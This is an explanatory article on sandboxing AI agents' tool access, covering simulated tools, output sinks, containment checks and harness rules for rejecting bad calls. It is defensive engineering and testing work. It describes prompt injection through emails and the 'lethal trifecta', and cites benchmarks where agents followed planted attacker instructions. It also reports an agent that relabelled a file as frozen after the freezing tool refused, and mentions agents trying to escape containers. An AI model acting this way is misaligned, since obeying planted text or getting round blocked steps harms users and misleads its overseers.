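# Sandboxing the tool access of AI agents: simulated tools, recorded outputs and rejected calls

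## Tool calls, side effects and the program that runs them

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that carries out actions for it. The model itself produces only text. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the model writes a structured request that names a piece of software, and the program decides whether to run that software, which may change something in the world. Sandboxing an agent's tool access means limiting what such requests can change. Developers do this mainly when testing agents, so that a mistaken payment doesn't cost anyone money, but some of the same methods also protect agents in live use.

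One method replaces each real tool with a simulated one that answers requests without contacting the real service. An in-memory adapter is a simulated tool that has the real tool's name and argument format but keeps its data only in the test program's memory. It is used alongside a process-local sink, a record inside the test program that receives everything the agent tries to send out and forwards none of it. Neither name is standard, and most papers use mock, stub, simulated backend or ledger for much the same things. The other method puts a call check in front of the tools, real or simulated, to reject requests that are unknown, malformed, repeated or issued several at once.

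### An office assistant with an invoice to pay

An office assistant might, for example, have four tools. `read_inbox` returns the messages in the user's mailbox, `get_balance` returns the balance of the firm's account, `send_email` sends a message, and `pay_invoice` transfers money to a supplier. The account holds 2,000 euros. One message contains an invoice for 900 euros, which the user wants the assistant to pay. If all goes well, the supplier receives 900 euros once and the account ends at 1,100 euros.

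The program around the model is called the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes its work as a loop. The harness sends the model a request, carries out any actions the response calls for, returns the results to the model, and repeats until the task is finished.

The first request contains the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments a call must have and their types. The schema for `pay_invoice` might require an invoice number and an amount. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions enter the model's input as text, in a syntax the model learned in training, so the model has no direct connection to the tools themselves.

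The model now replies, either with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request to run one named tool with given arguments. After reading the inbox and checking the balance, the assistant might produce this one:

```json
{
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice_id": "INV-17",
    "amount_eur": 900
  }
}
```

Field names differ slightly between providers (the arguments sit under `input` in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*), but the contents are the same. The invoice has not been paid yet. The harness looks up the tool's name and, if it allows the call, runs the code for `pay_invoice` with those arguments. It then sends the model another request containing the earlier conversation, the call and the call's result, which is marked with the same identifier, `call_07`. The model then writes either another call or a closing message to the user.

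The identifier matters because one reply may hold several calls (a batch), and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. Calls that run at the same time can finish in any order. Joshi explains that if a harness pairs results with calls by order of arrival, it closes the wrong call when the second one finishes first. His remedy is to match every result to its call by identifier, with exactly one result per call.

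### A request the harness may refuse

When a model calls a tool to pay an invoice, the harness runs the code that makes the payment, and it can refuse the call. Joshi treats the model as untrusted and writes that "its reply is a request, not a decision". OpenAI's sample code runs one function for `get_weather` and another for `send_email`, and it refuses any other name simply by raising an error.

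The harness answers a refused call with a stand-in result stating that the call did not run, because otherwise the conversation would contain a request without a result. Joshi counts 21 distinct outcomes for a tool call in his harness's code, including refusals and interruptions. Most of his evidence comes from this one program, which he built himself, so his list is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

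The same division of labour makes simulated tools possible. Anthropic's documentation notes that the model receives a tool's schema and whatever result the application returns, but never the tool's implementation. A developer can replace the code that contacts the bank with code that subtracts 900 from a number in memory, and the model's input stays the same as long as the result looks like something a bank would return. A crude simulation is easier to build and to keep harmless, but the developer learns less from it about how the agent would behave with the real tool, and the model may recognise it as a fake.

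### Side effects, undoing and repeating

A side effect is a change that a tool makes outside the conversation. `get_balance` has none. `send_email` has one, and it is irreversible because the sender can apologize afterwards but cannot undo the recipient's reading of the message. Moving a message to another folder is reversible, because the agent can move it back. After a call to `pay_invoice`, the firm may get its 900 euros back, but only if the supplier cooperates, so it is safer to treat that call as irreversible too.

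Whether an action can be undone is separate from whether it can safely be repeated. An operation is idempotent if performing it several times leaves the same state as performing it once. If *f*(*s*) is the state the operation produces from state *s*, this means *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*. Marking INV-17 as "approved" is idempotent, since a second mark changes nothing. A plain transfer of 900 euros changes the balance every time, so one call takes the account from 2,000 euros to 1,100 and a second identical call takes it to 200.

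The tool's author can make the same payment idempotent by having `pay_invoice` first check whether INV-17 is settled and, if it is, return the original receipt. The account would then hold 1,100 euros however many times the agent called the tool. An idempotent action can still do harm. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second deletion changes nothing, but the first one removes the file.

| Tool | Side effect | Can the user undo it? | Effect of a second identical call |
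|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | none, if reading leaves messages unmarked | nothing to undo | none |
| `get_balance` | none | nothing to undo | none |
| `send_email` | a message leaves the firm | no | the recipient gets it twice |
| `pay_invoice` (plain transfer) | 900 euros leave the account | only with the supplier's help | another 900 euros leave |

Repeated calls are a practical worry because of timeouts. Suppose the harness calls the bank and gets no reply for thirty seconds. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost, and the harness can't distinguish the two cases. Joshi found a case of this kind in his own program, where the harness reported a command with a three-second limit as timed out, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. Anyone who retried because of that report would have performed the action twice.

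Testing software has the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, develops Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models. Inspect's function for running commands in an isolated environment retries them by default after a timeout, because container services can be unreliable. *Sandboxing*, a page of AISI's Inspect documentation, tells developers that they can turn retries off for commands that are not idempotent.

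### What tools declare about themselves

To treat `get_balance` and `pay_invoice` differently, a harness needs information about what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for describing tools to agents and sending calls to those tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026).

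The protocol lets a tool's author attach four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it destroys things or only adds them, whether it is safe to call again with the same arguments, and whether it deals with outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A harness that follows the defaults assumes that a tool without hints can modify its surroundings, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

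These hints are close to the distinctions drawn above, but not identical. A developer could honestly mark `send_email` as non-destructive because an email adds something and destroys nothing, even though nobody can take the message back. A harness that asked for confirmation only before "destructive" calls would run it without asking. Nothing in the hints themselves enforces them, either. A server (the program that offers the tools) can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, and Model Context Protocol refers developers who need a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing.

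Hints about single tools also miss what tools can do together. Model Context Protocol cites software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three is open to data theft because a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions planted in the material it reads. Two of the office assistant's tools are enough to create this risk. `read_inbox` provides both private data and text written by strangers, and `send_email` provides a way to send the data out. A stranger could send the user an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox. With `pay_invoice` also available, the assistant might pay a forged invoice.

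One safeguard is to ask a person before each tool call. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires the application that hosts the agent to get the user's explicit consent before running any tool. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents regard these confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. An automated test with thousands of runs could hardly stop for a person at every call.

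### Stubs, mocks and fakes

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before agents, because a program that sends email or charges a card is awkward to test. Their general term for a pretend component is "test double". Coding Horror's *Test Doubles* traces the term to Gerard Meszaros, by way of the programmer Martin Fowler.

A stub gives canned answers, so a stub for `get_balance` would return 2,000 euros every time, even after the assistant had paid the invoice. A fake has a working implementation that takes some shortcut, typically an in-memory database, so a fake `get_balance` would return 1,100 euros after the payment. A mock specifies which calls it should receive, and could fail the test if `pay_invoice` ran twice. Fowler's definitions, which *Breaking the dependency, Interaction testing* reproduces, also mention a stub for an email gateway that records the messages it "sent"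 and so effectively acts as a process-local sink.

In these terms, an in-memory adapter is a fake. The Clean Code Blog (2014) counts simulators as fakes because they have real business behaviour and stubs do not, and warns that fakes can become extremely complicated. Sources use these terms inconsistently. A cross-reference table in *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* shows that other sources call Meszaros's test stub a "fake", "stub", "dummy" or "mock". When a paper on agents mentions "mock tools", the reader therefore has to look at what the tools do to tell whether they keep track of earlier calls.

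### Tooling, host and network

Replacing or refusing tools is only one way to contain an agent. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping into or compromising the computer that runs the test. Network isolation controls how the model interacts with external systems, including the internet. Simulated tools and call checks both belong to the tooling axis. For these methods, the other two axes mainly provide further barriers in case a tool does something its author did not intend.

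The axes are separate, which can surprise developers. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. If a developer gives the office assistant a sealed container, a walled-off environment on the host computer, and cuts the container's network connection, shell commands the assistant runs there cannot reach the internet. But the code of `pay_invoice` does not run in the container unless its author sends it there. AISI states that tool calls execute in the main process of the evaluation, that only work requested through the sandbox interface runs inside, and that the network setting does not restrict custom tools or built-in ones such as web search that bypass the sandbox. A `pay_invoice` that contacts the bank directly would therefore still pay 900 real euros, even with the container intact and its network off.

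The container configuration that Inspect generates blocks all network access, but a custom configuration replaces it, so the block is lost unless the developer adds it again. AISI points out in its documentation that the container software allows outbound internet access by default. For host isolation, AISI advises against relying on a container user without administrator rights to hold an adversarial model, since a capable model may acquire those rights inside its container. Even when a developer sets these precautions correctly, they can't distinguish a proper payment from a duplicate, because both are ordinary calls to a tool the assistant is supposed to have. Only the harness or the tool itself can stop the duplicate.

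## Building tools that act only in memory

With `pay_invoice` running outside the container, the developer could test against the real bank and mail service, but the number of calls grows quickly. Microsoft's *How to test agent skills without hitting real APIs* (2026) gives the example of 50 scenarios run on three models with five repetitions each, which makes at least 750 calls to the service in one session. Calls that write also alter the data that later runs depend on. If colleagues use the same service, a score may fall only because one of them edited a record between two runs. In-memory adapters avoid these problems, but somebody has to build them.

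### The interface and the starting state

The developer copies the name, description and argument schema from the real tool unchanged. The safest way is to have the real tool and the adapter load them from one shared file, because a hand-made copy goes out of date as soon as somebody adds an argument to the real tool.

Suppose the user has also asked the assistant to email the supplier once it has paid INV-17. The simulated office then needs a bank balance, an inbox and an empty sink:

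```
new_world():
    return {
        balance_eur: 2000,
        inbox: [message from the supplier: INV-17, 900 euros],
        next_receipt: 58213,
        sink: []
    }

read_inbox(world):   return a copy of world.inbox
get_balance(world):  return world.balance_eur
```

The harness calls `new_world` before every run. The function has to build new objects each time, which is easy to get wrong. If it returned the same inbox list twice, a message that the assistant moved in the first run would be missing from the second. Similarly, `read_inbox` returns a copy so that the rest of the harness can shorten or reformat the result without altering the mailbox.

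Agents that keep notes between conversations need more of their state reset before each run. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) recreates four things each time: the agent's working files, the harness's own state, whatever the agent has stored for later, and the state of the simulated services. Each of its 128 test cases hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads while doing an ordinary job. Depending on the model and the harness, between 4.0% and 23.9% of runs ended with the attacker's influence written into lasting state, such as the agent's memory or its configuration. If the next run had inherited that state, it would have tested an already compromised agent.

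For containers, AISI's Inspect gives every test case its own sandbox instance, even when the developer defines the sandbox once for a whole group of cases, and copies the case's starting files into it. A new sandbox does not reset data that an adapter keeps in the main process, because those data are outside the sandbox.

### Sending to a sink

The two tools with outside effects write to the sink and return what the real service would have returned:

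```
send_email(world, to, subject, body):
    append {kind: "email", to, subject, body} to world.sink
    return {status: "sent"}

pay_invoice(world, invoice_id, amount_eur):
    accepted = (amount_eur <= world.balance_eur)
    append {kind: "payment", invoice_id, amount_eur, accepted}
        to world.sink
    if not accepted:
        return {status: "rejected", reason: "insufficient funds"}
    world.balance_eur = world.balance_eur - amount_eur
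    world.next_receipt = world.next_receipt + 1
    return {status: "paid", receipt: world.next_receipt}
```

`pay_invoice` records refused payments as well as accepted ones, so the developer can see that the assistant tried to pay 9,000 euros. The assistant has no tool for reading or editing the sink, so it can't alter the record. Some live systems also hold emails and payments in a record and release them later, but a test sink has no code for releasing anything.

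The receipt should look like one from the bank. A number such as `TEST-0001` would be an obvious clue that no payment took place, and Microsoft points out that even a working folder called "eval" might reveal a test. Numbering receipts sequentially from the same starting number in every run makes the logs of two runs easier to compare.

The simulated payment tool should handle duplicate calls as the real one does. The pseudocode deliberately pays INV-17 twice if the assistant calls the tool twice, as a plain transfer would. An adapter that ignored the duplicate would hide the mistake the developer is looking for. Developers will have to find out by experiment how closely the rest of the behaviour must match.

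*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) uses simulated tools that act only in memory to catch unsafe steps as they happen. In one scenario, an assistant handles building permits, and a user presses it to close a permit even though the source records show that a fire inspection is still pending. The assistant gives in at the third message. Its call changes only the simulated permit, and the environment records the state change and the assistant's use of a forbidden tool.

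### Comparing the result with what should have happened

When the assistant has finished, the test program compares the state and the sink with the intended outcome:

```
run_test(task):
    world = new_world()
    run_agent(task, tools bound to world)
    payments = accepted payments in world.sink
    emails   = emails in world.sink
    check world.balance_eur == 1100
    check payments == [INV-17, 900 euros]
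    check emails has one entry, addressed to the supplier
    check world.inbox is unchanged
    save the results and the log, then discard world
```

The balance alone would be weak evidence. Two payments of 450 euros also leave 1,100 euros in the account, and so does a single payment of 900 euros on a forged invoice. The developer can use the sink to distinguish these cases and to check the adapter, because the closing balance must equal the opening balance minus the accepted payments, here 2,000 − 900 = 1,100. If the two differ, the adapter's code is at fault and the run provides little evidence about the assistant.

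The comparison has to cover unwanted effects as well as wanted ones. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the language model Kimi K2.6, running in an agent harness called OpenClaw, completed the user's task in 97.1% of runs and carried out the attacker's instruction in 80.9%. It must therefore have done both in at least about 78% of runs, so a test that checked only whether the task was completed would have passed nearly all of the compromised runs. Another model, GPT-5.4, assigned these labels from the transcripts, state changes and network records, so the figures depend on its judgement. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* mentions a milder fault of the same type, in which an agent leaves extra files behind.

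Comparing only the final state of a run also misses anything the agent did and then undid. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a script named `audit.py` while editing a document. The script creates an unauthorized directory, which a later cleanup step removes. The final state shows no trace of the directory, and the log shows only that the script ran.

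Fu and colleagues address this by checking the intermediate states as well. Let *σ*₀ be the state before the first call and *σ*ⱼ the state after the *j*-th completed call, up to the last one, *σ*ₘ. Let *P*(*σ*) mean that no unauthorized directory exists in state *σ*. Fu and colleagues test *P*(*σ*ⱼ) for every *j* from 0 to *m*, whereas a final-state comparison tests only *P*(*σ*ₘ). They write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, and use an existing model checker to verify them against the recorded run. A tool that created and removed the directory within one call would still go undetected, because the directory would be absent from both *σ*ⱼ₋₁ and *σ*ⱼ.

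Fu and colleagues observe only the parts of the environment that appear in their rules, since recording the whole state of a real computer after each step is impractical. The simulated office, by contrast, is small enough to copy whole after every call. The sink doesn't need copying, because entries are only ever added to it. If the bank adapter had a cancel function, the assistant could pay a forged invoice, cancel the payment and restore the balance, but the payment would still be in the sink.

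### When the assistant cannot cause an outside effect

The assistant cannot cause an outside effect through its tools if every tool it can reach is an in-memory adapter and no adapter holds real credentials or a network client (code that can open connections to other machines). The model's text takes effect only when the harness runs a tool, and running an adapter only changes `world` and returns a value, so no call changes anything outside the test program, whatever the model writes.

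This holds for a hostile model as much as for a careless one, provided the harness does nothing else with the model's text. For example, if the harness displays replies in a browser that automatically loads images from addresses the model has written, the model has another way to reach outside the sandbox.

The second condition is needed because developers often make an adapter by editing the real tool, and parts of the original can remain. A leftover network client could send the inbox to a stranger's server without needing the bank's password. Leftover credentials could appear in an error message and so enter the conversation with the model.

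A shell or code-execution tool breaks the first condition because the agent can write its own network client and use any passwords it finds in the test program's environment. Some tools run code without looking like code tools, such as an adapter that evaluates a formula in one of its arguments as program code. Other tools run code outside the developer's machine. According to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, Inspect's code-execution tool gives the model a Python environment in the model provider's infrastructure, outside any Inspect sandbox.

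With many tools, it is also easy to leave a real client in place by mistake. The developer might replace the payment code in `pay_invoice` but overlook a helper function that notifies the firm's accounting system, or a file tool supplied by the test program might work outside the sandbox. Live credentials in the environment make such a mistake much worse, because the real service will accept the call. The test program should therefore start in an environment whose only key is the one it needs to reach the model.

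The last common failure is a simulated tool that falls back to the real service. WireMock, a tool for simulating web services, lets developers answer some requests with canned responses and forward others to the real service, which is useful when part of a new service isn't finished. But if an agent can pay invoices, a forwarded request may make a real payment.

Dev Proxy, the program that Microsoft's testing guide recommends, carries a similar risk. Microsoft's *MockResponsePlugin* describes a setting that returns an error for any request without a matching simulated response, but the setting is off by default. A simulated response also applies only to GET requests, which normally just read data, unless the developer names another method. If a developer simulates the bank's payment address but forgets to name the method, payments can still reach the bank because only reads from that address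 are simulated.

### Counting outgoing calls

The containment argument depends on code that may be wrong, so it needs a test. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) shows one way to do this. Its system stands between an agent and external Model Context Protocol servers and refuses any tool that is not on the operator's list for that server. In the tests, an in-memory stub replaces the function that sends requests over the network and counts how often the system calls it. After each refused call, the test checks that the count is still zero. This catches a system that sends the request anyway and then reports a refusal.

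Metere had a small language model, Llama 3.2, invent 27,025 different tool names that might slip past the list. The system refused them all, with no network writes. The large number of names adds little evidence, because the system compares names exactly, so thousands of wrong names test much the same few lines of code. Metere's company also makes the system. The adversarial tests were more useful for exposing a flaw in an earlier version, which did not enforce the list of server addresses for which a signed approval was valid.

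For the office assistant, the developer could place the counter in the network library that all the tools would have to use:

```
outgoing_calls = 0

connect(address):
    if address is the model provider and the harness is calling:
        open the connection
    else:
        outgoing_calls = outgoing_calls + 1
        raise error "network use in a simulated run"
```

At the end of the run, `outgoing_calls` must be zero. This counter registers only traffic that passes through the replaced function. If a tool starts a separate mail program, the message leaves and the counter stays at zero, so the developer should also block the test program's other connections in the operating system. One test should deliberately open a forbidden connection and expect a count of one, because a counter that somebody forgot to connect would otherwise pass every test. Metere guards against a similar false pass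 by making tests that need a local model fail if they can't reach one.

He keeps his live test separate from the in-memory ones. It runs only if the operator sets an explicit flag and supplies real credentials, so a developer is unlikely to start it by accident. When he ran it against Google's Gmail server, the system allowed a permitted tool and blocked a forbidden one before any network call.

### Inside the process, on a local server, behind a proxy or in a container

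An adapter inside the test program is the simplest arrangement and the easiest to reason about, because calls never leave the process. The developer must be able to replace the harness's tool code. The adapter also bypasses the real tool's code for building requests and reading replies, so tests won't catch bugs in that code.

A local mock server tests that code too. The real `pay_invoice` runs, but the developer replaces the bank's address with one on the same machine. Microsoft objects that somebody has to write a server that handles filtering, paging, updates and deletions properly, and that the server goes out of date when the real service changes. Microsoft also points out that some agents read the service's address in their instructions. Changing the address to `localhost` then changes the text the model works from, so the developer no longer tests quite what users will get. The office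 assistant doesn't have this second problem, because the bank's address is in the code of `pay_invoice`, where the model never sees it.

Microsoft prefers a proxy, a program that intercepts the agent's requests to the real addresses and answers them locally. One such program, Dev Proxy, needs a configuration file with the service's address, the operations to simulate and some starting data. It restores that data on every run. In Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026), a team used Dev Proxy to show altered documentation pages to an agent at the pages' usual addresses without publishing the changes.

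The guide lists as an advantage that the agent works against the live service, with no change to its code, as soon as the developer removes the proxy. For containment this is a drawback, because the assistant's payment goes to the real bank if the proxy isn't running or if some program's traffic bypasses it. If a local mock server crashes, the payment fails because nothing answers at that address. A developer who chooses a proxy should therefore give the agent fake credentials and set the proxy to block unmatched requests.

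| Placement | What it tests beyond the agent's choices | Main cost | If the simulation is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the test program | little | the tool's own network code goes untested | the call fails, unless a real client remains |
| Local mock server | the tool's network code | building and updating the server | the call fails |
| Proxy at the real addresses | network code and unchanged instructions | routing all traffic through the proxy | the call may reach the real service |
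| Container or virtual machine, no outside network | programs the agent writes and runs | more setup and security upkeep | the call fails |

An agent that has to run arbitrary code, such as a programming assistant, needs an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system and generally separates the agent from the host more strongly than a container does. AISI supplies Inspect plugins for both and intends the virtual-machine plugin for high-risk evaluations. AISI is currently concerned mainly that agents will damage infrastructure by accident, but it also runs tests in which agents deliberately try to escape.

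Simulated services can run in neighbouring containers. AISI describes an internal network on which containers can reach one another but nothing outside. Fu and colleagues similarly run agents in isolated containers that can reach a local "attacker" server. This server hands out harmless imitations of malware and receives the made-up data that agents leak. It acts as a sink, although it is a separate program.

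An assistant with both a shell and a payment tool needs a container for the shell and an adapter for the payment tool. Under Inspect, shell commands in the container can't reach the adapter or the sink, which stay in the main process. If the shell had full access to the machine that holds the sink, the agent might change the simulated balance or delete its own entries.

### Products and their default settings

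Several agent products available in 2026 are usable straight away but leave users to turn on containment. OpenClaw's sandboxing, for example, is off by default, according to its documentation. When a user turns it on, commands and file edits move into the sandbox, but the central "gateway" process stays on the host, as does any tool the user has explicitly allowed to run outside. The documentation says the sandbox is not a perfect security boundary.

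Inspect comes with two environments. One uses Docker containers. The other, `local`, runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and UK AISI's *Sandboxes* warns developers to use it only if the evaluation is already inside another sandbox. Separate packages provide six more environments, for Kubernetes clusters, the cloud services Daytona and Modal, two kinds of virtual machine, and NVIDIA's OpenShell, which adds rules for file and network access. According to AISI, the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research use its open-source packages for their own tests. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features it needs, but AISI leaves security updates to the user.

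These products isolate the agent, and Dev Proxy can also provide a basic simulated service. The developer still has to specify how the firm's bank behaves and which payments count as correct.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing capability

*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) ranks three places to put a rule by how well each worked in the company's own research agent. The strongest was software in which the forbidden step could not occur. A check after the run was weak because it came too late to undo anything. The weakest was a rule in the prompt, such as telling an assistant with real tools that this is a test and it must not pay anyone, although that would be much less work than building tools that act only in memory.

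In one project, the agent was supposed to freeze a manuscript against further changes, but the freezing tool rejected the call. The agent then saved the file again with a label saying it was frozen. IdeaHorizon reports no benchmark, so the ranking is little more than a developer's experience with its own product. The incident is still useful because it shows that blocking a step in one tool doesn't help if another tool can produce the same result. The same problem arises when an agent has a shell alongside a simulated payment tool.

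Experiments also suggest that instructions reduce unsafe behaviour but don't reliably prevent it. Jia and colleagues ran 1,072 scenarios on 12 agents under two prompts. One told the agent it was trusted to work independently, and the other strictly prohibited actions outside normal operations. The prohibition reduced unsafe behaviour in most of the risk categories they measured. Across both prompts, the judging models rated 47.1% of runs unsafe, though that average doesn't show how often agents disobeyed the prohibition. A developer testing an agent with a real bank account would want the rate under the prohibition to be zero, not just lower.

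Recognising a danger doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it, either. Bai and colleagues found that, on OpenClaw, the model GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. Both happened in at least 46.9% of runs.

The wording of a text can also affect an agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee. In the documentation experiments at Microsoft, the agent always ignored a tip that recommended a particular program, wherever the team put it on the page. A warning that the agent's existing plan would fail changed its behaviour in all five runs. The advice concerned a software upgrade, so the results are weak evidence of how agents treat an explicit safety rule from their developer, but they suggest that a developer should test the effect of a sentence before relying on it.

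Small failure rates add up over a test session. If the assistant obeyed the instruction not to pay in 99% of runs, independently each time, the developer should expect seven or eight real payments over the 750 runs in Microsoft's example. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁵⁰, or about 99.95%. In-memory adapters that meet both containment conditions prevent all real payments, whatever the model does.

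Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that further training can remove the controls inside a model, including any restraint its developer trained into it, while controls in the surrounding platform can persist. For example, a payment adapter with no connection to the bank is just as safe after the model is altered.

The developer could also prevent payments by deleting `pay_invoice` from the list of tools, but would then learn nothing about how the assistant pays invoices. With an in-memory adapter, the assistant can still make the same mistakes it would make with the real tool, such as paying an invoice twice, and the developer can find them in the sink.

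## Rejecting unknown, malformed, repeated and parallel calls

A call check can refuse a duplicate payment before the assistant makes it, while the sink shows the duplicate only afterward. But in a test, the check can hide mistakes the developer wants to see, because a refused payment never reaches the adapter or the sink. The harness should log refused calls with their arguments so that these mistakes stay visible. With in-memory adapters, the developer can also run the same scenarios without the check and count how often the assistant would have paid twice.

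### Six checks before a tool runs

```
handle(reply, run):
    for each call in reply, in the order written:
        reason = refuse(call, reply, run)
        if reason is none:
            run.calls_left = run.calls_left - 1
            log that the call is starting
            result = run the tool
        else:
            result = error: "Not executed: " + reason
        log the result under call.id
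    send all the results to the model

refuse(call, reply, run):
    return the first reason that applies, otherwise none:
    1. the call is not from the complete reply that just arrived
    2. call.name is not on this run's list of tools
    3. call.arguments do not fit the tool's schema
    4. the call repeats an operation already started or done
    5. the reply contains more calls than the batch rule allows
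    6. run.calls_left is 0
```

The harness checks each call immediately before running it, so it checks the second call in a reply against the balance left by the first. It also logs the call before the tool starts, following Joshi's rule for every call with side effects. If the harness crashes during a payment, it finds a logged call without a result when it restarts. It can then tell the model that the outcome is unknown and to check it before repeating the call.

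The check should also fail closed, meaning that the harness refuses a call whenever the check hits an error or cannot decide. Otherwise, a badly malformed call could get through by crashing the schema validator.

### Where the call came from

The harness should run only calls from the reply it has just received from the model provider. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes an exception in the Python version. If a program starts the agent with a message history that ends in a tool call, the agent runs that tool without querying the model. Anyone who can write to the stored history could choose an invoice and have the assistant pay it. The documentation advises developers to build the history only from their own application's data. If outsiders can influence it, the developer should remove tool calls from the end until the last message has none, because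 removing one message can leave another call at the end. Forged tool results elsewhere in the history can still mislead the model.

For the same reason, the harness should read calls only from the part of the reply that the provider reserves for them. Otherwise the assistant might trigger a payment by quoting an email that contains the text of a `pay_invoice` call.

The reply must also be complete. Joshi lists half-written calls from interrupted replies among the things a harness may run by mistake. If a reply is cut off after the first digit of the amount in `"amount_eur": 900`, a lenient parser that supplies missing brackets could turn it into a payment of 9 euros. Identifiers also need checking, because a second attempt at a reply may reuse those of the abandoned one, and weak models sometimes send blank or duplicate identifiers.

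This step can block a call that a person approves the next morning, after the harness has restarted and the original reply is no longer current. The harness can either keep calls awaiting approval in its own protected record or ask the model to issue the call again.

### Exact tool names

A model may call a tool that doesn't exist or that the developer left out of this run. The harness compares the name with a fixed list and rejects anything else, without looking for the nearest match. A call to `email_draft` is probably an attempt to save a draft, and a harness that ran `send_email` instead would send the email.

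With external tools, the list has to identify the server as well as the tool. Metere describes hostile MCP servers that give a tool the same name as a legitimate one, so that the harness sends calls to the wrong server. An entry that ties `pay_invoice` to the bank's server prevents this. Other servers return a harmless schema when the harness requests their tools, then change it before the call. The harness can guard against this by saving the schema at the start of the run and refusing calls if the server's version no longer matches.

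An exact list blocks legitimate work when the list is wrong. The prompt in Joshi's own harness mentioned two tools that were missing from the request's tool list. Both could be loaded on demand, but a model that called them straight away would have called tools it had not been given. The research agent in *Research-Native by Construction* checks for such mismatches when it starts. It offers the model only tools that are named in the current task's configuration, exist, permit this use and are supported by the machine. If a configuration names a tool that forbids the use, loading fails with an error. If the agent silently dropped the tool instead, the prompt would still mention it, and the model would seem to the developer to be ignoring instructions.

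### Malformed arguments and extra fields

The validator compares the arguments with the tool's schema and rejects any call with missing fields, values of the wrong type or fields the schema doesn't list. Many programs ignore extra fields, but this can hide a mistake. If the assistant adds `"date": "2026-12-01"` to a `pay_invoice` call and the tool ignores it, the bank pays today while the assistant proceeds as if the payment were scheduled for December.

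Arguments can fit the schema and still be wrong. If the schema requires only a number, `"amount_eur": -900` passes. The simulated `pay_invoice` would accept it because −900 is less than the balance, and subtracting it would raise the balance from 2,000 to 2,900 euros. Requiring a positive amount in the schema prevents this. No schema can detect that the assistant wrote INV-71 instead of INV-17 if both invoices exist.

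The harness should also parse the arguments once and pass the parsed values to the tool. Joshi found that many faults in harnesses come from two components interpreting the same input differently, such as a check that classifies a command as harmless and a shell that runs something else. The same fault could affect payments. If a call contains `amount_eur` twice, first as 9 and then as 9,000, the check's parser may keep the first value and the tool's parser the last, so the check would approve 9 euros and the tool would pay 9,000.

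Strict validation blocks correct calls when the schema is out of date. If the bank adds an optional reference field and the developer doesn't update the schema, the harness will reject payments that the bank would have accepted.

### Repeated calls

The assistant might pay INV-17, read the inbox again, find the invoice still there and pay it a second time. The second call has a new identifier, so the harness has to compare the requested actions to detect the repeat.

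Exact matching compares the tool's name and arguments byte by byte. It catches simple loops but misses a repeated payment if the fields are in a different order or the amount is written as 900.0 instead of 900. Normalising the arguments first solves this by sorting the fields and writing every number the same way. It can also make different calls match, since removing leading zeros is harmless in an amount but turns account 0042 into account 42.

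Neither comparison catches an email that the assistant resends in different words. Joshi saw a small model repeat its closing message to the user in this way in three of ten runs. With an instruction not to repeat itself, it did so in five of ten. A display rule that showed only one closing brought the number to zero. The samples are too small to show that the instruction made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

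A repeated call with identical arguments isn't necessarily a mistake. If the user asks the assistant to wait for a customer's transfer before paying, it may call `get_balance` every minute with the same empty arguments. This is called polling, and a rule against identical calls would block it at the second call. Similarly, if the supplier lets the firm pay INV-17 in two instalments of 450 euros, the assistant has to call `pay_invoice` twice with the same invoice number and amount.

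Rejecting repeated calls only within a set time helps only a little. Joshi mentions harnesses that refuse a message between agents if the same text arrived within about ten minutes, and notes that this also refuses legitimate repeats. For example, two instalments of the same payment might be due on the same afternoon.

What the harness needs to know is whether two calls belong to the same logical operation, meaning one intended action, however many calls the assistant makes to carry it out. The harness can record this with an explicit operation identifier. When the user approves the two instalments, it creates `INV-17/1` and `INV-17/2`, each for 450 euros, and `pay_invoice` gets an extra argument for the identifier:

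```
claim(operation_id, arguments):
    op = the approved operation with this identifier
    if there is none, or arguments differ from op:  refuse
    if op.state is "done":      return the earlier receipt
    if op.state is "started":   refuse: "outcome unknown, check first"
    op.state = "started"
    allow the payment
```

The harness should set the state to "started" only after the call has passed the remaining checks. Otherwise, a payment refused for exceeding the budget would look like one with an unknown outcome. After a successful payment, the harness sets the state to "done". If the bank definitely rejected the payment, the harness sets the state back to "open" so that the assistant can try again later. If the bank's reply was lost, the record cannot show whether the bank paid.

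| Situation | Exact matching | Normalised arguments | Operation identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment, same text | refuses | refuses | refuses or returns the receipt |
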